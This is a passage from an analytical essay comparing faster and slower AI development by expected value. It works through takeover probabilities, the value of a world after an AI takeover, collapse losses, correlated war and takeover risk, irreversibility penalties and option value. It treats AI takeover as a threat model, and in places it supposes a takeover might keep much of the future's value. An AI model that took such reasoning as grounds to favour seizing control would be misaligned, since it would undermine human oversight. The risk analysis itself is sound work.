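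The ranking is just as sensitive to the probabilities. At *L* = 0.10 and *m* = 0, faster AI would be the better option if its takeover risk were below 3.5% rather than the assumed 5%. If we count only deaths, it would be the worse option if the risk were above about 12%. Ord warns that his estimates could be off by a factor of three, so the risk could be anywhere from 1.7% to 15%, a range that includes both break-even points.

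The same error might also affect both takeover figures. If the true figures are three times as high, at 15% and 6%, faster AI would still have fewer expected deaths (666 million against 720 million). But its disadvantage in lost potential would grow from 0.015 to 0.075, because the gap between the two takeover risks would be 9 percentage points instead of 3.

A high takeover value favours faster AI. If *m* is 0.8 and *L* is 0.10, faster AI loses 0.013 and slower AI loses 0.022, so faster AI wins by 0.009. Now suppose that faster AI also carries a 0.1% chance of a suffering-dominated future, and slower AI a 0.04% chance. The difference is only 0.06 percentage points, but it cancels the advantage if such a future is 15 times as bad as extinction:

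0.009 ÷ 0.0006 = 15

A badness of 15 corresponds to −14 on the value scale. If the suffering-dominated future is worth less than −14, slower AI is better. At −49, the value used earlier for a near miss, slower AI would be better by 0.021.

Nobody can currently tell a 0.1% chance of such a future from a 0.04% chance, or say with any confidence whether faster or slower AI makes it more likely. If slower AI carried the 0.1% risk, perhaps because a less careful government would build the first superintelligence, the same calculation would strengthen the case for faster AI. Someone who gives suffering a very large weight can therefore reach either conclusion, depending on differences in probability that are too small to estimate.

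### Mistakes that can reverse the answer

Many of the benefits people expect from advanced AI depend on alignment. Suppose that humanity has a 50% chance of extinction without AI, that aligned AI would remove this danger, and that a takeover would leave nothing of value. Building AI then improves the chance of a good future if the takeover risk is below 50%. Someone who counts the full benefit of preventing extinction even when AI takes over would weigh a certain gain of 0.5 against a loss of 0.5 that occurs only in a takeover, and would wrongly conclude that building AI is worthwhile at any takeover risk below 100%.

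A smaller version of this mistake can affect the main example. AI might avoid taking over and still be too unreliable, or too widely distrusted, to prevent wars. Suppose faster AI has a 70% chance of working as hoped, 25% of making no difference to other dangers, and 5% of taking over. If the 1% and 0.2% in the table apply only when it works as hoped, the true chance of a collapse is 2.7% (0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 8%), and that of extinction is 0.39%. With *L* at 0.36 and *m* at 0, faster AI loses 0.064 instead of 0.056. Slower AI loses 0.059, so it becomes the better choice.

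Treating linked dangers as independent can also mislead. *Extinction of the human species* warns that a nuclear war would severely weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats. War could also make AI more dangerous, by pushing governments to deploy systems before anyone had tested them properly. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war, and that the takeover risk is 13% if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. The average takeover risk is 5%:

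0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%

Preventing the war would lower the takeover risk from 5% to 3%. If *m* is 0, that saves 0.02 of the future's value, as much as removing a 20% risk of a collapse with an *L* of 0.10. A model that treated war and takeover as independent would leave out this benefit. A war could also lower the takeover risk, since destroying chip factories might delay dangerous AI. Either way, the calculation should count the war's effect on takeover risk only once, in *L* or in the takeover row.

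Shulman and Thornley reasonably say that plausible correlations between risks wouldn't change the total much. Their 17% total for the century assumes the risks are independent, and it couldn't exceed 18% however they were correlated. But a decision about AI depends on how that decision would change the total, and links between the risks matter much more for that.

Another mistake is to compare AI with a world that has no risks, rather than with the best alternative that governments would realistically adopt. In the main example, faster AI loses 0.053 and slower AI loses 0.038, so the difference is 0.015. Supporters of faster AI can make the opposite mistake by assuming that slower AI means doing nothing else about war and disease. If treaties and better safeguards on nuclear weapons cut the chance of a collapse under slower AI from 8% to 4%, then with *L* at 0.36 and *m* at 0, the loss under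 slower AI falls from 0.059 to 0.044, well below the 0.056 for faster AI.

The five values of *L* from users of Arepo's simple calculator range from 0.02 to 0.96 and average 0.38. That average is above the break-even point of 0.31, so with *m* at 0 it favours faster AI. But three of the five values favour slower AI, and so does the median of 0.19. Someone who considered all five equally likely to be right should use the average, because much more is at stake if the high values are right. Reporting only the average would still hide the disagreement and make the conclusion look far more secure than it is.

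Averaging *m* and the takeover risk separately can simply give the wrong answer. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard or easy:

| | Takeover risk, faster AI | Takeover risk, slower AI | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 9% | 3.6% | 0 |
| Alignment is easy | 1% | 0.4% | 0.8 |
| Average | 5% | 2% | 0.4 |

If *L* is 0.22, calculating the loss in each case separately and then averaging gives 0.050 for faster AI and 0.046 for slower AI. Using the averages from the start gives 0.034 for faster AI and 0.040 for slower AI, which reverses the ranking. The results differ because most takeovers would happen in the world where alignment is hard and *m* is 0. The relevant value of *m* is its average among the takeovers that would happen, which is only 0.08 here.

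### Extra weight for irreversible outcomes

Some people would give extinction and takeover extra weight because they are permanent, and that could change which option is better. With *L* at 0.36 and *m* at 0, faster AI is slightly better, losing 0.056 against 0.059 for slower AI. If the losses from extinction and takeover count 1.5 times as much, faster AI loses 0.082 and slower AI loses 0.074, so slower AI is better. A multiplier of about 1.15 would be enough to reverse the ranking.

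The objection is that this counts permanence twice. Extinction already has a badness of 1 rather than 0.36 because nobody recovers from it. Most of the loss from a collapse is permanent too, because the delay itself usually adds little to *L*. If all permanent losses get the same extra weight, both totals rise by nearly half and the ranking stays the same.

This objection is convincing when the unit is long-term potential, but not when it is deaths. A death count gives no weight to a permanent loss of control, so a penalty would add a harm that the count leaves out. In the main example, slower AI would become the better choice if extinction and takeover each counted as about 13.4 billion more deaths than they caused (294 million ÷ 0.022). Anyone who thinks humanity's future matters much more than the lives of people now alive would accept a penalty that large, while someone who cares only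 about those lives would reject it.

There is a better reason to avoid irreversible choices, which is that people may learn something important before they have to commit themselves. The benefit of being able to act on what they learn is **option value**. Suppose *L* is 0.10 and *m* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The losses are:

| | Faster AI | Slower AI |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
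| *m* = 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| Average | 0.028 | 0.028 |

On average, the two courses are equally good. But if people could first learn the correct value of *m*, they would choose faster AI when *m* was 0.9 and slower AI when it was 0.1, and their average loss would be 0.022. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth up to 0.006, the same as lowering collapse risk by 6 percentage points.

This benefit comes from ordinary expected value once the calculation includes the later decision, without any extra weight for permanence. It also depends on learning something. Nobody has observed how an AI system behaves once it has secure control of the world, so a few years of research might reveal little about *m*. Research might reveal much more about the takeover risk itself, by testing whether alignment methods work on increasingly capable systems.

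Waiting helps only if it also keeps the choice open. People who delayed AI would still face the risk of war, which could destroy their chance to use what they had learned. If that risk lowered expected value by more than 0.006 during the delay, it would be better to choose immediately, even though the choice could never be undone.
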